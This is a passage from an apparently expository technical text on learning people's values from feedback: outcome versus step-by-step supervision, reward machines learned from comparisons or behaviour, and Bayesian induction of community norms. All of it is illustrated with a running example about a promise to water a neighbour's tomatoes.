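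The weakness of this method is that it relies on people's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more consistently someone chooses one option over another, the larger the inferred difference in value. If two weeks are identical except that in one of them the neighbour gives Ana a tomato, she will presumably choose that week every time, and fitting the model to her choices will assign the tomato an enormous value. Christiano and colleagues had already modified the model by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people still make some mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

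### One judgment for the whole trajectory or one for each step

Outcome supervision gives a learner one score for a complete trajectory, while process supervision gives a score for every step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that under certain assumptions outcome supervision needs only modestly more data, even though the learner has to work out which steps contributed to the score.

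They consider n trajectories of H steps each. For every trajectory the learner sees the states, the actions and the total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It has N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct, and it picks the one whose totals fit best. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error in predicting the average total reward of a policy π is then at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C ln(N/δ) / n).

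The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows no faster than the cube of the trajectory length H, so doubling H multiplies that number by at most eight. Even a learner that sees the reward for every step needs a number of examples proportional to C in the worst case.

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often π visits the state and takes the action to how often the policy that produced the data does. Suppose Ana produced the data by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to water, and π waters every day. If the state records only the day, π waters twice as often as the coin policy on each day, so C = 2. Earlier analyses used the corresponding ratio for complete trajectories. The coin policy waters every day of the week in one week out of 128 on average, so that ratio is 128. For a 30-day month, it is more than a billion.

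Errors can cancel, so it is not obvious that the small factor is enough. A learner that overrated Monday and underrated Tuesday by the same amount would still get the total right. Jia and colleagues' argument relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends on the past only through the current state. Trajectories through the same state therefore combine many different beginnings with many different endings. If the learner's error varied between beginnings, errors on the endings could not cancel it in every combination, and some totals in the data would be wrong. So a learner that fits the totals well must make nearly the same error on every beginning that leads to a given state, and likewise on every ending that follows from it. Such errors do little damage when a new policy visits the same states in different proportions.

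A similar guarantee holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, but if totals range from 0 to V, the error bound includes a factor of V × exp(2V). When one trajectory is worth 10 more than another, the worse one should win only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a realistic number of answers would provide little evidence about whether the gap is 10 or 12. If longer trajectories also have a wider range of totals, this factor can grow exponentially with length, even though the bound's explicit dependence on H is not exponential.

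Limited coverage causes problems in practice. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

Jia and colleagues assume that suitable data already exists. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has to collect its own. They give an algorithm whose data needs also grow with H³, provided that a single distribution of states and actions would cover everything the agent's possible policies might do. They extend the guarantee to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

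Without good coverage, learning from whole trajectories can take far more data than learning from individual steps, even when each trajectory has only two steps. Chen and colleagues construct problems with a reward described by d numbers. The number of attempts an agent needs grows roughly with d² if it sees the reward for each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the sum of the two rewards. The value of a trajectory in these problems is still a sum of step rewards, so additivity alone does not ensure that an agent can learn efficiently from judgments of whole trajectories.

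### Fading signals and mathematical proofs

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Jia and colleagues. He considers a process such as a production line, where an inspector sees only whether the finished product passes. Suppose a product is either sound or defective, and each later stage switches it from one condition to the other with probability p. The evidence about an early stage then shrinks by a factor of η = (1 − 2p)² at every later stage. To tell whether a stage was working properly, with a combined error probability of at most ε, an inspector needs at least

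(1 − ε)² / (ηᵏΔ²)

final results, where k is the number of stages still to come and Δ² measures how much difference the fault makes at first.

With p = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and Δ² = 0.2, the minimum is about 350 results for a fault ten stages before the end. It rises to about 30,500 for twenty stages and 2.6 million for thirty. Emadi uses the term "critical horizon" for the point beyond which a given number of results is not enough.

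In Jia and colleagues' setting, the feedback is the total reward, which includes the first step's reward in full however many steps follow. In Emadi's setting, an inspector sees only the final condition of the product, where the effects of the first step may have disappeared. Emadi also notes that coverage in his setting gets exponentially worse with trajectory length, so Jia and colleagues' assumption fails there.

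Ana's tomatoes are an extreme case, because after Wednesday night's rain no number of weekend inspections could show whether she kept her promise. If she judges an account of the whole week instead, the rain doesn't matter. Emadi's bound limits what a learner can find out from how histories end, which is a different problem from learning from people's judgments of complete histories.

How serious the bound is depends on what a person values. With the numbers above, a fault twenty stages from the end changes the chance of passing the final inspection by less than 0.3 percentage points, so a manufacturer who cares only about the pass rate loses little by overlooking that one fault. Someone who cares about the step itself, as Ana cares about keeping her word, loses much more.

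Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using language models that are now several generations old. The models wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on the step labels and another on whether the final answer was correct, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to a new problem. The model trained on steps did clearly better, picking correct solutions to 78 per cent of the 500 test problems. On more recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 73 per cent, against 64 per cent for the model trained on final answers.

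The two large models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller ones. The small models all learned from the same solutions, and the large reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Step labels worked better than whole-solution labels at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large reward model than when they came from checking the final answer, partly because incorrect reasoning sometimes reaches the correct answer.

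None of this contradicts Jia and colleagues' theorem. A solution had about eleven labelled steps on average, and 11³ is more than 1,300, so the theorem would allow a large difference in data needs even if all its assumptions held. They do not hold here, because the label for a final answer is not a total of step rewards, and the step labels together carry extra information about where the first mistake was. Also, in a language model that writes one word at a time, the state is the entire text so far. Two texts that differ in their first word never share a state again, so C becomes as large as the factor for complete trajectories.

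Jia and colleagues acknowledge this last point. They also suggest that when step labels do better in experiments, the cause is probably shortcomings in the algorithms rather than a lack of information. That may be true for robots that return to the same positions repeatedly, but it seems too strong for text, where their guarantee offers little.

### When value is not a sum of step rewards

If Ana has promised to water every day for a week and thinks keeping half of the promise is worse than abandoning it, no sum of daily rewards can represent her preferences, even if the reward differs from day to day. She would rather not water at all than water only from Monday to Thursday, so the rewards for those four days must add up to less than zero. The same is true of Friday to Sunday. The total for all seven days must then be less than zero, but she prefers watering every day to not watering at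 all.

A learner that fits a Bradley–Terry model with summed daily rewards will still produce an answer. Let w be the reward for watering on any day, and suppose Ana repeatedly compares weeks with seven, four and no days of watering. If she always answers according to her preferences and sees each pair equally often, the best fit is w ≈ 0.18. The fitted model predicts that she will prefer a half-kept promise (four days) to an abandoned one (none) 67 per cent of the time, though she never does, and more answers of the same kind would not change this prediction.

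The result also depends on which questions the learner asks. If it asks Ana to compare four days with none three times as often as each of the other pairs, the best value of w is negative, and the model recommends never watering. The choice of questions affects only how quickly the learner finds the right rewards if a sum can represent her values, but otherwise it also affects which rewards the learner finds.

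The results on ambiguity change too, because Skalse and colleagues describe which step rewards are compatible with the data, and here none are. Comparisons of whole weeks still have a clear meaning, and in unlimited numbers they would reveal Ana's utility for each week. Comparisons of fragments lack a clear meaning because the value of a fragment depends on the rest of the week. If Ana sees a clip of herself ignoring the tomatoes on Wednesday, she can't say how bad that is without knowing what she promised on Sunday and did on Monday and Tuesday.

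Recording the past in the state makes value a sum again, but it also worsens coverage. If the state on Sunday records whether Ana watered on each of the previous six days, the coin-tossing data contain the state "watered every day so far" only once in 64 weeks, and watering in that state once in 128. C rises from 2 to 128, the same as for complete trajectories. If the state records only whether she has missed a day, C is still 128, because the state for a perfect week is equally rare. Recording less of the past leaves fewer rewards to estimate, but somebody would still have to collect more weeks in which she watered every day.

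Products are an easier case. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, because one mistake is enough to ruin a proof. Emadi points out that a sum can be misleading here. In a 100-step argument whose steps are each 99 per cent reliable, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the probability that all of them are correct is only 37 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps the ranking of solutions, but it can change the ranking of gambles. A certain score of 0.5 has the same average as an even chance of 0.9 or 0.1, but the gamble has a much lower average on the logarithmic scale.

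### How much of a history a person can judge

Longer trajectories give people more to consider in each comparison. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, while beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the clip. They chose the shortest clips for which this was true. They also tested single frames on the robotics tasks, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* favours comparing single states where possible, because looking at one frame of a game is easier than watching a whole video. Both can be right, since easier comparisons may also teach less.

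If judging time kept growing in proportion to clip length, comparing whole histories would soon become impractical. If a pair of 1.5-second clips takes four seconds to judge, a pair of ten-minute recordings would take about 27 minutes, and 700 such comparisons would take more than 300 hours. Akrour and colleagues had earlier used whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, but needed less than ten times as much human time because their clips were short.

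A learner can reduce the number of comparisons it needs by choosing them well. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes an algorithm that gathers pairs of whole trajectories in batches and selects only the most informative pairs for a person to compare. It describes each step by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so it has to learn only one weight per feature. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm was competitive with learning from the true reward and needed few comparisons. But its efficiency comes from the features, and it treats two trajectories with the same discounted feature totals as equal even if the person prefers one of them.

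In theory these trajectories never end, so in practice someone has to cut them short. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that discounting makes this safe, since with a discount factor of 0.99, the steps after the first 459 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. This reasoning doesn't apply to Ana's promise, because what she does on the last day determines whether she has kept it. If the cut removed only Sunday, a week in which she kept her promise could look the same as one in which she broke it.

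Another option is to have people inspect a long process at intervals. Emadi shows that if the signal fades at the same rate throughout, the checkpoints should be evenly spaced. In one of his examples, where η = 0.9, a learner with a million final results can judge roughly the last 110 steps. A process of 1,000 steps would then need at least nine checkpoints. But this works only if the inspector can judge the process at each checkpoint, and Emadi mentions proof steps that look irregular on their own but are valid in context.

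The labellers in Lightman and colleagues' experiment partly addressed this problem by reading each solution from the beginning and judging every step in light of the previous ones. Such judgments can express more than a Markov reward can. If a person scores each step by how much it improves the history so far, her scores add up to her utility for the complete history, as in Bowling and colleagues' construction. She still has to read the whole history, and she may want to revise an early score when she sees what follows.

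Even someone who watches everything on the screen may miss what matters. The standard rewards for the robotics tasks include a penalty for using too much force at the joints, which Christiano and colleagues removed because a person watching a video cannot see the forces. In another task, a pendulum sometimes swung out of view. If contractors could see it in only one of the two clips, and it hadn't fallen there, the instructions told them to prefer that clip. The learner discarded pairs that contractors said they could not compare, so it received no information about the cases that people found hardest to judge.

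Summaries of long histories create the same problem. Suppose Ana gets a one-line report each week giving the weather and the condition of the tomatoes. A rainy week in which she kept her promise to water them and a rainy week in which she broke it produce the same report. She will call them a tie, and the fitted reward for watering after a promise will be zero. An agent acting for her would then have no reason to water when it expected rain. Adding the promise and the watering to the report would solve this, but someone would have to know that they belonged there. Her answers could not reveal the omission, because both reports would look complete to her.

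## Promise-keeping as a value that needs only a small memory

A sum of daily rewards cannot represent Ana's promise, because each day's reward doesn't depend on earlier days. But to know what to do, she only has to remember whether she has promised, not the whole week. A reward machine, a format that Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds this kind of memory to a reward function. It is a finite automaton, meaning it has a fixed number of memory states. At each step it reads the set of events that have just happened, moves to another memory state or stays in the same one, and issues a reward. The value of a history is the sum of these rewards.

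### A machine with three memory states

Three events matter for Ana's promise: she makes it, she waters the tomatoes, and the deadline passes. Any combination of them can happen on the same day, so there are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. The machine starts with no promise outstanding and follows these rules.

| Memory state | What happens that day | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None outstanding | Ana makes a promise | Outstanding | 0 |
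| None outstanding | Anything else | None outstanding | 0 |
| Outstanding | She waters | None outstanding | +1 |
| Outstanding | The deadline passes and she hasn't watered | Broken | −1 |
| Outstanding | Anything else | Outstanding | 0 |
| Broken | She waters late | None outstanding | 0 |
| Broken | Anything else | Broken | 0 |

Suppose that on Sunday she promises to water on Wednesday. The machine moves to "outstanding" on Sunday and stays there on Monday and Tuesday.

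- If she waters on Wednesday, the machine returns to "none outstanding" with a reward of 1. Nothing else happens that week, so the history is worth 1.
- If she doesn't, the machine moves to "broken" with a reward of −1, and the history is worth −1.

Rain on Wednesday night leaves the tomatoes equally healthy in both histories, so they end the same way, but they have different values. In a week without a promise, the machine never leaves its starting state, and the total is 0 whether she waters or not.

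The "broken" state is needed only because a new promise does not count until Ana has made up for the old one. If a new promise counted immediately, "broken" would lead to the same future rewards as "none outstanding", and two memory states would be enough.

An agent can use the machine by treating the state of the world and the memory state as a pair. The reward is Markov over these pairs, so standard planning and learning methods apply. This triples the number of states, so a world with 20 states becomes a problem with 60 pairs.

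This machine gives a higher reward to a week with a kept promise than to a week with no promise, so an agent that maximised its total reward would make promises just to earn the reward for keeping them. Replacing the +1 with 0 removes this incentive and is still consistent with everything Ana has expressed so far. To choose between the two machines, a learner would have to ask her to compare a kept promise with no promise.

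### How many examples a small machine needs

Written out in full, the table has 24 entries, one for each memory state and input. Each entry specifies one of three next states and one of three rewards, which makes nine possibilities. There are therefore at most 9²⁴ machines of this size, and about 76 bits are enough to pick one out. By the Occam bound from the ten-event world, which ties sample size to description length, a learner that finds a machine of this size agreeing with

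(24 ln 9 + ln 20) / 0.05 ≈ 1,115

labelled histories has an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Each label is the correct total for that history, with no mistakes. The same number of error-free comparisons between pairs of histories would give the same guarantee for new comparisons.

The formula does not depend on the length of the histories. By contrast, an unrestricted utility function needs a separate value for each of the 8²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences, which is more than a billion billion.

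The same method gives the numbers for other machines.

| What the machine must track | Memory states | Events | Bits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week of watering, fully kept, half-kept or abandoned | 4 | 2 | 57 | 856 |
| One promise | 3 | 3 | 76 | 1,115 |
| Separate promises to two neighbours | 9 | 6 | 3,163 | about 43,900 |
| One promise, with seven irrelevant events | 3 | 10 | 9,738 | about 135,100 |

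The machine in the first row represents Ana's view that keeping half of a week-long promise is worse than abandoning it, which neither sums of daily rewards nor networks without circles could represent. Its memory states are "start of the week", "watered every day so far", "never watered so far" and "some of each", and it gives its reward when the week ends.

The other rows show that the advantage can disappear quickly. Each extra event doubles the number of entries. A learner that also allows for seven irrelevant events, such as rain and visitors, therefore needs more examples than the bound required for an arbitrary ranking of the 1,024 histories in the ten-event world. Adding a second neighbour multiplies the number of examples needed by about 40.

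With a better description, the learner can avoid many of these extra bits. If it assumes that both neighbours' promises follow the same three-state machine, it again needs only about 76 bits. Irrelevant events also add fewer bits if the learner can describe many entries with one logical formula, such as "she waters, whatever else happens".

A machine with a small average error can also be wrong about the cases that matter most. If Ana tosses a coin each day to decide whether to water, a machine that gives the wrong value to every perfect week is still right about more than 99 per cent of weeks. Reducing the permitted error to 0.1 per cent raises the number of examples for one promise to about 55,700.

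### Learning the machine from comparisons

Dana Angluin's L* (1987) is the standard algorithm for learning an automaton by asking questions. It puts two beginnings of a history in the same memory state if every continuation gives the same result after both. For example, watering earns 1 after a promise and 0 after an uneventful day, so these beginnings need different memory states.

*Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) describes the two kinds of query that L* uses. The teacher answers a membership query by giving the correct result for one sequence of events. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies a sequence for which the automaton gives the wrong result.

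Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replace the first kind of question with comparisons, because people are better at comparing things than at giving them exact numbers. Their algorithm, REMAP, works as follows:

1. Combine a list of beginnings with a list of continuations, and sort the resulting sequences by asking the teacher which of two is better or whether they tie.
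2. Give each sequence an unknown value, using the same unknown for sequences that tie.
3. Put two beginnings in the same memory state if they tie after every continuation on the list. If the same event then leads from them to different memory states, add a continuation that separates them. If an event leads to a memory state not yet on the list, add it. Repeat until neither happens.
4. Choose numbers that agree with the teacher's answers, and propose the resulting machine.
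5. If the teacher rejects it, add the counterexample and its correct value to the data, and continue from step 1.

In Ana's case, all one-day histories tie at first, because she cannot keep or break a promise on the day she makes it. The first proposal therefore has one memory state. The teacher might reject it with the counterexample "promise, then water", which is worth 1. REMAP then finds that watering after a promise ranks above watering after an uneventful day, and adds a second memory state.

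If the teacher always answers correctly, REMAP finds the smallest correct machine. Each time the teacher rejects a proposed machine, the learner discovers either another memory state or the value of another reward level. With n memory states and r reward levels, it therefore makes at most n + r − 1 proposals. The number of comparisons grows no faster than mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

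REMAP attaches each reward to a memory state instead of a move between states, so "none outstanding" must split into one state where Ana has just kept a promise and one where she hasn't. "Broken" splits in the same way, which gives Ana's machine five memory states in this format. REMAP would need at most seven proposals. If no counterexample is longer than five days, the proof of the guarantee implies that there are at most 1,800 sequences to sort.

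In tests on 14 tasks in two simulated grid worlds, Hsiung and colleagues found that sorting N sequences took about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons. For 1,800 sequences, that is about 2,850 comparisons, or eight hours at ten seconds each. Ana would probably need less time, since 1,800 is an upper limit.

### What the teacher has to know

Ana would struggle to find the mistakes in a complete machine by inspecting it, as would a real person checking a complete preference network. Hsiung and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the teacher tests each proposal on random sequences. For a 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, the first proposal needs 74 tests, the seventh needs 157, and all seven together need 811. In the experiments, this version found the correct machine more often as the number of tests per proposal increased.

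The tests still require the teacher to know the correct value of each sequence. The teachers in the experiments were programs that knew the true machine, so the results do not show how REMAP would perform with people. The guarantee also assumes that the teacher ranks all sequences consistently and that the teacher and the learner both know the complete lists of events and reward levels. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work.

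Another difficulty is that REMAP compares the final rewards of two sequences rather than their totals, so a history in which Ana has just kept her promise beats one in which she kept it yesterday and did nothing today. Someone answering for her would have to judge the last day in light of everything before it, much as the labellers in the mathematics experiment judged each step of a solution. Alternatively, the output could be a verdict on the whole history so far, such as "kept", "no promise" or "broken". This works if a few verdicts are enough, but not if the value is a total that can keep growing.

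Asking about arbitrary sequences is also difficult if the answers have to come from experience. Velasquez and colleagues point out that to learn the reward for "red, blue, red", a learner must first find a way to make those events happen in that order. Some earlier researchers let the learner assume a negative answer after a set number of failed attempts. The problem doesn't arise if a person can judge imagined histories.

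Rewards may also vary by chance. In an example from Velasquez and colleagues, an agent delivers coffee to an office, but 10 per cent of the time the coffee is too weak and the agent gets no reward. Their learner separates two beginnings only if the frequencies of their rewards differ by more than chance would explain. Their test needs about 740 observations of each to distinguish a reward that arrives 90 per cent of the time from one that always arrives, even with a fairly loose threshold (α = 0.05). The figure of 1,115 examples for Ana's machine assumes no such noise.

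### Learning the machine from behaviour

Ana's behaviour can also reveal her memory states. If she waters dry soil after a promise but not after an uneventful day, she must be distinguishing between the two pasts. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use this idea to infer a reward machine without seeing any rewards or memory states:

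1. Collect every pair of event sequences after which the agent behaves differently in the same state of the world.
2. Look for a machine with one memory state that never puts both members of such a pair in the same memory state. If there is none, try two memory states, then three, and so on.
3. Use standard inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that explain the behaviour.

In step 2, they translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true.

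The learner must know how the world works, which event each state represents, and an upper limit u on the number of memory states. It must also know how often the agent takes each action after every sequence of events up to a certain length. Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of |S| × u² is always enough, where |S| is the number of states in the world.

To see why, suppose we run the true machine and the learned one side by side. There are at most |S| × u² combinations of a world state and a memory state from each machine. A history longer than this must repeat a combination, and cutting out the steps between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that reaches the same combination. Any disagreement between the machines therefore already appears in the shorter histories.

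For a world of 20 states and three memory states, the guarantee requires sequences of 180 steps, but much shorter ones can be enough. In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in order on a grid of 16 squares. The guaranteed length was 256 steps, but sequences of six steps were enough to identify the memory states and the moves between them, except for the names of the memory states.

The method also works only if the agent chooses well. Shehab and colleagues assume that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its choices, which makes better actions more frequent, much as Boltzmann rationality does. If Ana often forgot her promises, a learner using this method could mistake her forgetfulness for a preference. The proof also requires the exact frequencies. Frequencies estimated from data nearly always differ a little by chance, so a learner would need a rule for deciding which differences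 are real.

Even with exact frequencies, the learner recovers the machine only up to policy equivalence, so it may find any machine that would produce the same behaviour in the same world. In one example, a robot should stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through arrangement d. It receives a reward of 1 forever if it succeeds, but only 0.2 once and nothing afterwards if it passes through d.

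After either result, the robot's actions no longer affect its rewards, so it acts at random. Its behaviour after "a, then b" is therefore the same as after "a, then d, then b", although the first history is much better. With a limit of four memory states, the learner found more than 1,000 arrangements that fitted the behaviour. With a limit of three, it found a machine that also fitted but was smaller than the true one.

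The same could happen with Ana if the neighbour moved away on Thursday. She would then have no tomatoes to water, whether or not she had kept her promise. Her later behaviour might therefore not show that she regretted breaking it, but a direct comparison of the two weeks would.

### Learning which events matter

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the need for somebody to supply the list of events. The learner is given only the agent's state at each step, and must infer both the memory states and which states of the world count as the same event. The required length is still at most |S| × u², and the learner must still be given a model of how the world works, the agent's behavior after each history, and a limit on the number of memory states.

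In a simulated warehouse with 16 squares, a robot had to visit a pickup point and a drop-off point in turn while avoiding a danger zone. Using sequences of up to nine steps, the learner correctly grouped the squares into four kinds of place and recovered how the task moved from one stage to the next. The 12 solutions it found differed only in their names for the memory states and events.

Learning with less prior knowledge required more computation. In a task of patrolling four rooms, sequences of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to put in different memory states, and storing them took almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues reduced this by choosing which histories to examine. Their method keeps a sample of the machines that still fit the data, looks for pairs of histories that about half of them put in the same memory state, and checks the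 agent's behaviour after those histories. With a sample of 200 machines and histories of up to 13 steps, it found the correct solution in 96.6 per cent of trials. It stored only about 292,000 pairs and took roughly half as long as the exhaustive method.

This is progress on the problem of vocabulary, but the learner can still discover that certain states count as "making a promise" only if the description of the world distinguishes a conversation in which Ana promises from one in which she doesn't. Shehab and colleagues suggest that models already trained on other data might help a learner extract events from richer observations such as images.

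### The difficulty of finding the smallest machine

Even with enough examples, the learner has to find a small machine that fits them. In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given set of labelled sequences is NP-hard. Checking all 9²⁴ three-state machines at a billion per second would take about 2.5 million years.

Practical searches can do much better, because a SAT solver rules out many machines at once. In the 2025 experiments by Shehab and colleagues, where the events were known, the solver needed less than seven seconds for each task. When the learner also had to discover the events in the patrol task, the exhaustive search took almost two hours on average.

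Learning is easier when the learner can choose its questions. Gold's result concerns data already collected, whereas L* and REMAP request the sequences that distinguish one memory state from another. With a suitable teacher, the number of questions they need grows only polynomially. REMAP also doesn't need a limit on the number of memory states in advance, but its advantages require harder work from the teacher.

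### Machines that the data cannot separate

A learner with unlimited computing power may still be unable to choose between two machines. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) describes a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. She may believe that delays tend to persist into the next period, but her records can never test this because she never uses the route in the period after a late delivery.

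They prove that if two models give the same probabilities to everything that can happen under a fixed way of behaving, data from that behaviour never change the odds between them. Two models can agree in this way even if the behaviour reaches every memory state. In their example, an agent sees a cue at the start of a maze and can then either wait or run to the end. One model predicts that the cue determines what the agent finds there, and the other predicts that a coin toss does. An agent that always waits reaches both of the first model's memory states, one for each cue, but never finds out whether the cue matters.

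The theorem covers worlds whose responses depend on the past through a finite memory. It also covers rewards that take only finitely many values, because the learner can treat each reward as an observation.

Suppose Ana gives the correct value for every week she lives through, and the learner is considering two machines. In the machine above, she can make up for a broken promise by watering late. In the other, "broken" is permanent. If Ana always keeps her promises, both machines assign the same values to her weeks, however many there are. The shortest history that separates them has five steps: she promises, misses the deadline, waters late, promises again and keeps the second promise. The last step earns 1 in the first machine and 0 in the second.

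Murjani and Patel provide an algorithm that finds such histories. It follows both models through every combination of memory states that the observed behaviour can reach, and checks whether their predictions ever differ. If they do, the algorithm returns the shortest history that leads to a difference. Otherwise, no amount of data from that behaviour can distinguish the models. The running time is proportional to the number of combinations, and the algorithm checked about a million of them in less than five seconds.

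Trying actions at random works poorly when the route is long. In a simulated corridor of eight rooms, five trials of the right experiment typically changed the odds between two models by a factor of about 1,000, while five random trials changed them by a factor of about 1.15. Choosing each step for the information it provides by itself can also fail. In all four main test problems, the first step provided no information, and the step-by-step method reliably found a useful experiment in only two.

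Ana doesn't have to break a promise to help the learner. The learner can describe the five-step history and ask whether she prefers it to one in which she breaks a promise and does nothing more. The totals are 0 and −1 if late watering makes amends, and both are −1 if it doesn't. One sincere answer is therefore enough to distinguish the two machines, provided the learner has thought of both, whereas her behaviour might never distinguish them. The algorithm compares only two stated models at a time, and Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether a set of data identifies one model within a whole class.

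### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic expresses similar conditions as formulas. It adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so Ana's rule becomes

always (promise → (not deadline until watered)).

This formula means that whenever she makes a promise, no deadline passes before the day she waters. Software can translate such a formula into an automaton that reads the same sets of events as a reward machine does. For someone who knows the notation, the formula is easier to write and check than a table with 24 entries. But a history either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so a month with one broken promise counts the same as a month with ten. A reward machine can penalise each broken promise separately.

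Many formulas fit any finite set of examples, just as many rewards do. Shehab and colleagues note that researchers usually handle this problem by restricting the learner to certain templates or classes of formula.

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) replaces human judges with an automaton. In one version, the automaton tracks how many parts of a task an agent has completed in the right order, and a program ranks trajectories by this number and by the distance to the next goal. A learner then fits a reward function to the rankings. Nobody has to choose a reward for every move of the automaton, and agents trained this way learned tasks that depend on the order of events. However, someone has to specify the task before training, so the learner never has to discover from people's answers that the order matters.

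## Learning a community's norms as explicit rules

Norms are rules that forbid, require or permit a kind of action in a kind of situation. The main attraction of learning them is that people in a community share them, so a learner doesn't have to start again with each person. Ana probably shares her rule about promises with most of her neighbours, and a newcomer to the street could learn it by watching any of them.

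### Sixty-eight candidate rules

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates a small community that lives on apples. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster where there are more apples around them, but more slowly as the nearby river gets dirty, so somebody has to clean the river. The agents have marked territories, and each looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

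Rules in this world take two forms:

- A prohibition names an action and an effect that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.
- An obligation names a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent dirty must clean it within 20 steps.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate rules (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) by combining a few conditions and thresholds. Some would be odd in any community, such as "don't move while facing east". Any subset of the 68 could be in force, so there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible systems of rules. The learner begins by assigning each rule a 0.05 probability of being in force, independently of the others.

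It then watches the other agents and updates its beliefs at every step:

1. For each rule v, work out how an agent that wants apples would plan if v were the only rule in force. Breaking a prohibition costs 1.
2. Turn the plan into predictions by assuming Boltzmann rationality, so that the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(Qᵛ(s, a)). Here Qᵛ(s, a) is the value of taking a in state s and planning well afterwards.
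3. Multiply the old probability of v by the predicted probability of what the agents actually did, and rescale. In symbols, P_new(v) ∝ π(a | h, s, v) × P_old(v), where h is the history so far.

Treating each rule as if it were the only one is an approximation. An exact learner would have to update every possible subset.

### An update by hand

Suppose a newcomer to Ana's village is considering two rules. The land rule forbids taking apples from other people's land, and the last-apple rule forbids taking the last apple on a tree. We can use the simulation's values for an apple and a violation, and ignore everything else.

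If no rule applies, taking an apple is worth 1 and walking past it is worth 0, so a villager walks past with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. If a rule forbids taking the apple, taking it is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and she walks past with probability 0.5. Seeing her walk past therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.5/0.27 ≈ 1.86, and seeing her take the apple multiplies them by 0.5/0.73 ≈ 0.68.

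| What the newcomer sees | Land rule | Last-apple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| A villager passes a full tree on someone else's land | 0.089 | 0.050 |
| Another villager does the same | 0.154 | 0.050 |
| A third passes the last apple on someone else's tree | 0.253 | 0.089 |
| A fourth takes the last apple on her own tree | 0.253 | 0.063 |

Seeing people show restraint ten times, with no violations, raises the probability of a rule from 0.05 to 0.96. If the penalty for breaking a rule were 3 instead of 1, five observations would be enough, because people would break it less often. Restraint is also stronger evidence of a rule when the apple is more tempting.

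The newcomer can draw these conclusions only because she already knows that the villagers like apples. If they all disliked apples from other people's land, they would behave the same way. The learner in the simulation avoids the ambiguity of the shopper's case by starting with a model of how the other agents plan and what they find rewarding, so it has to infer only the rules.

### What the simulated agents learned

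Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran four experiments, with 13 runs per condition. In one, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules for 300 steps. A rule counted as learned once the probability the newcomer gave it reached 0.95.

| Steps watched | Share of the five rules learned | Share of the learned rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
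| 300 | 83% | 32% |

The newcomer found most of the rules quickly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms as habits, by trial and error. The comparison is loose, because they took the second figure from other studies and did not run a trial-and-error method in their own world. Their learner also started with much that a trial-and-error learner has to discover, including the list of rules.

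The last column shows that, by the end, the newcomer had accepted roughly 13 rules, of which only about four were real. The averages for communities with fewer rules imply a similar number of false ones, between about nine and twelve, even when the community had a single rule. The newcomer accepted more false rules as it observed more.

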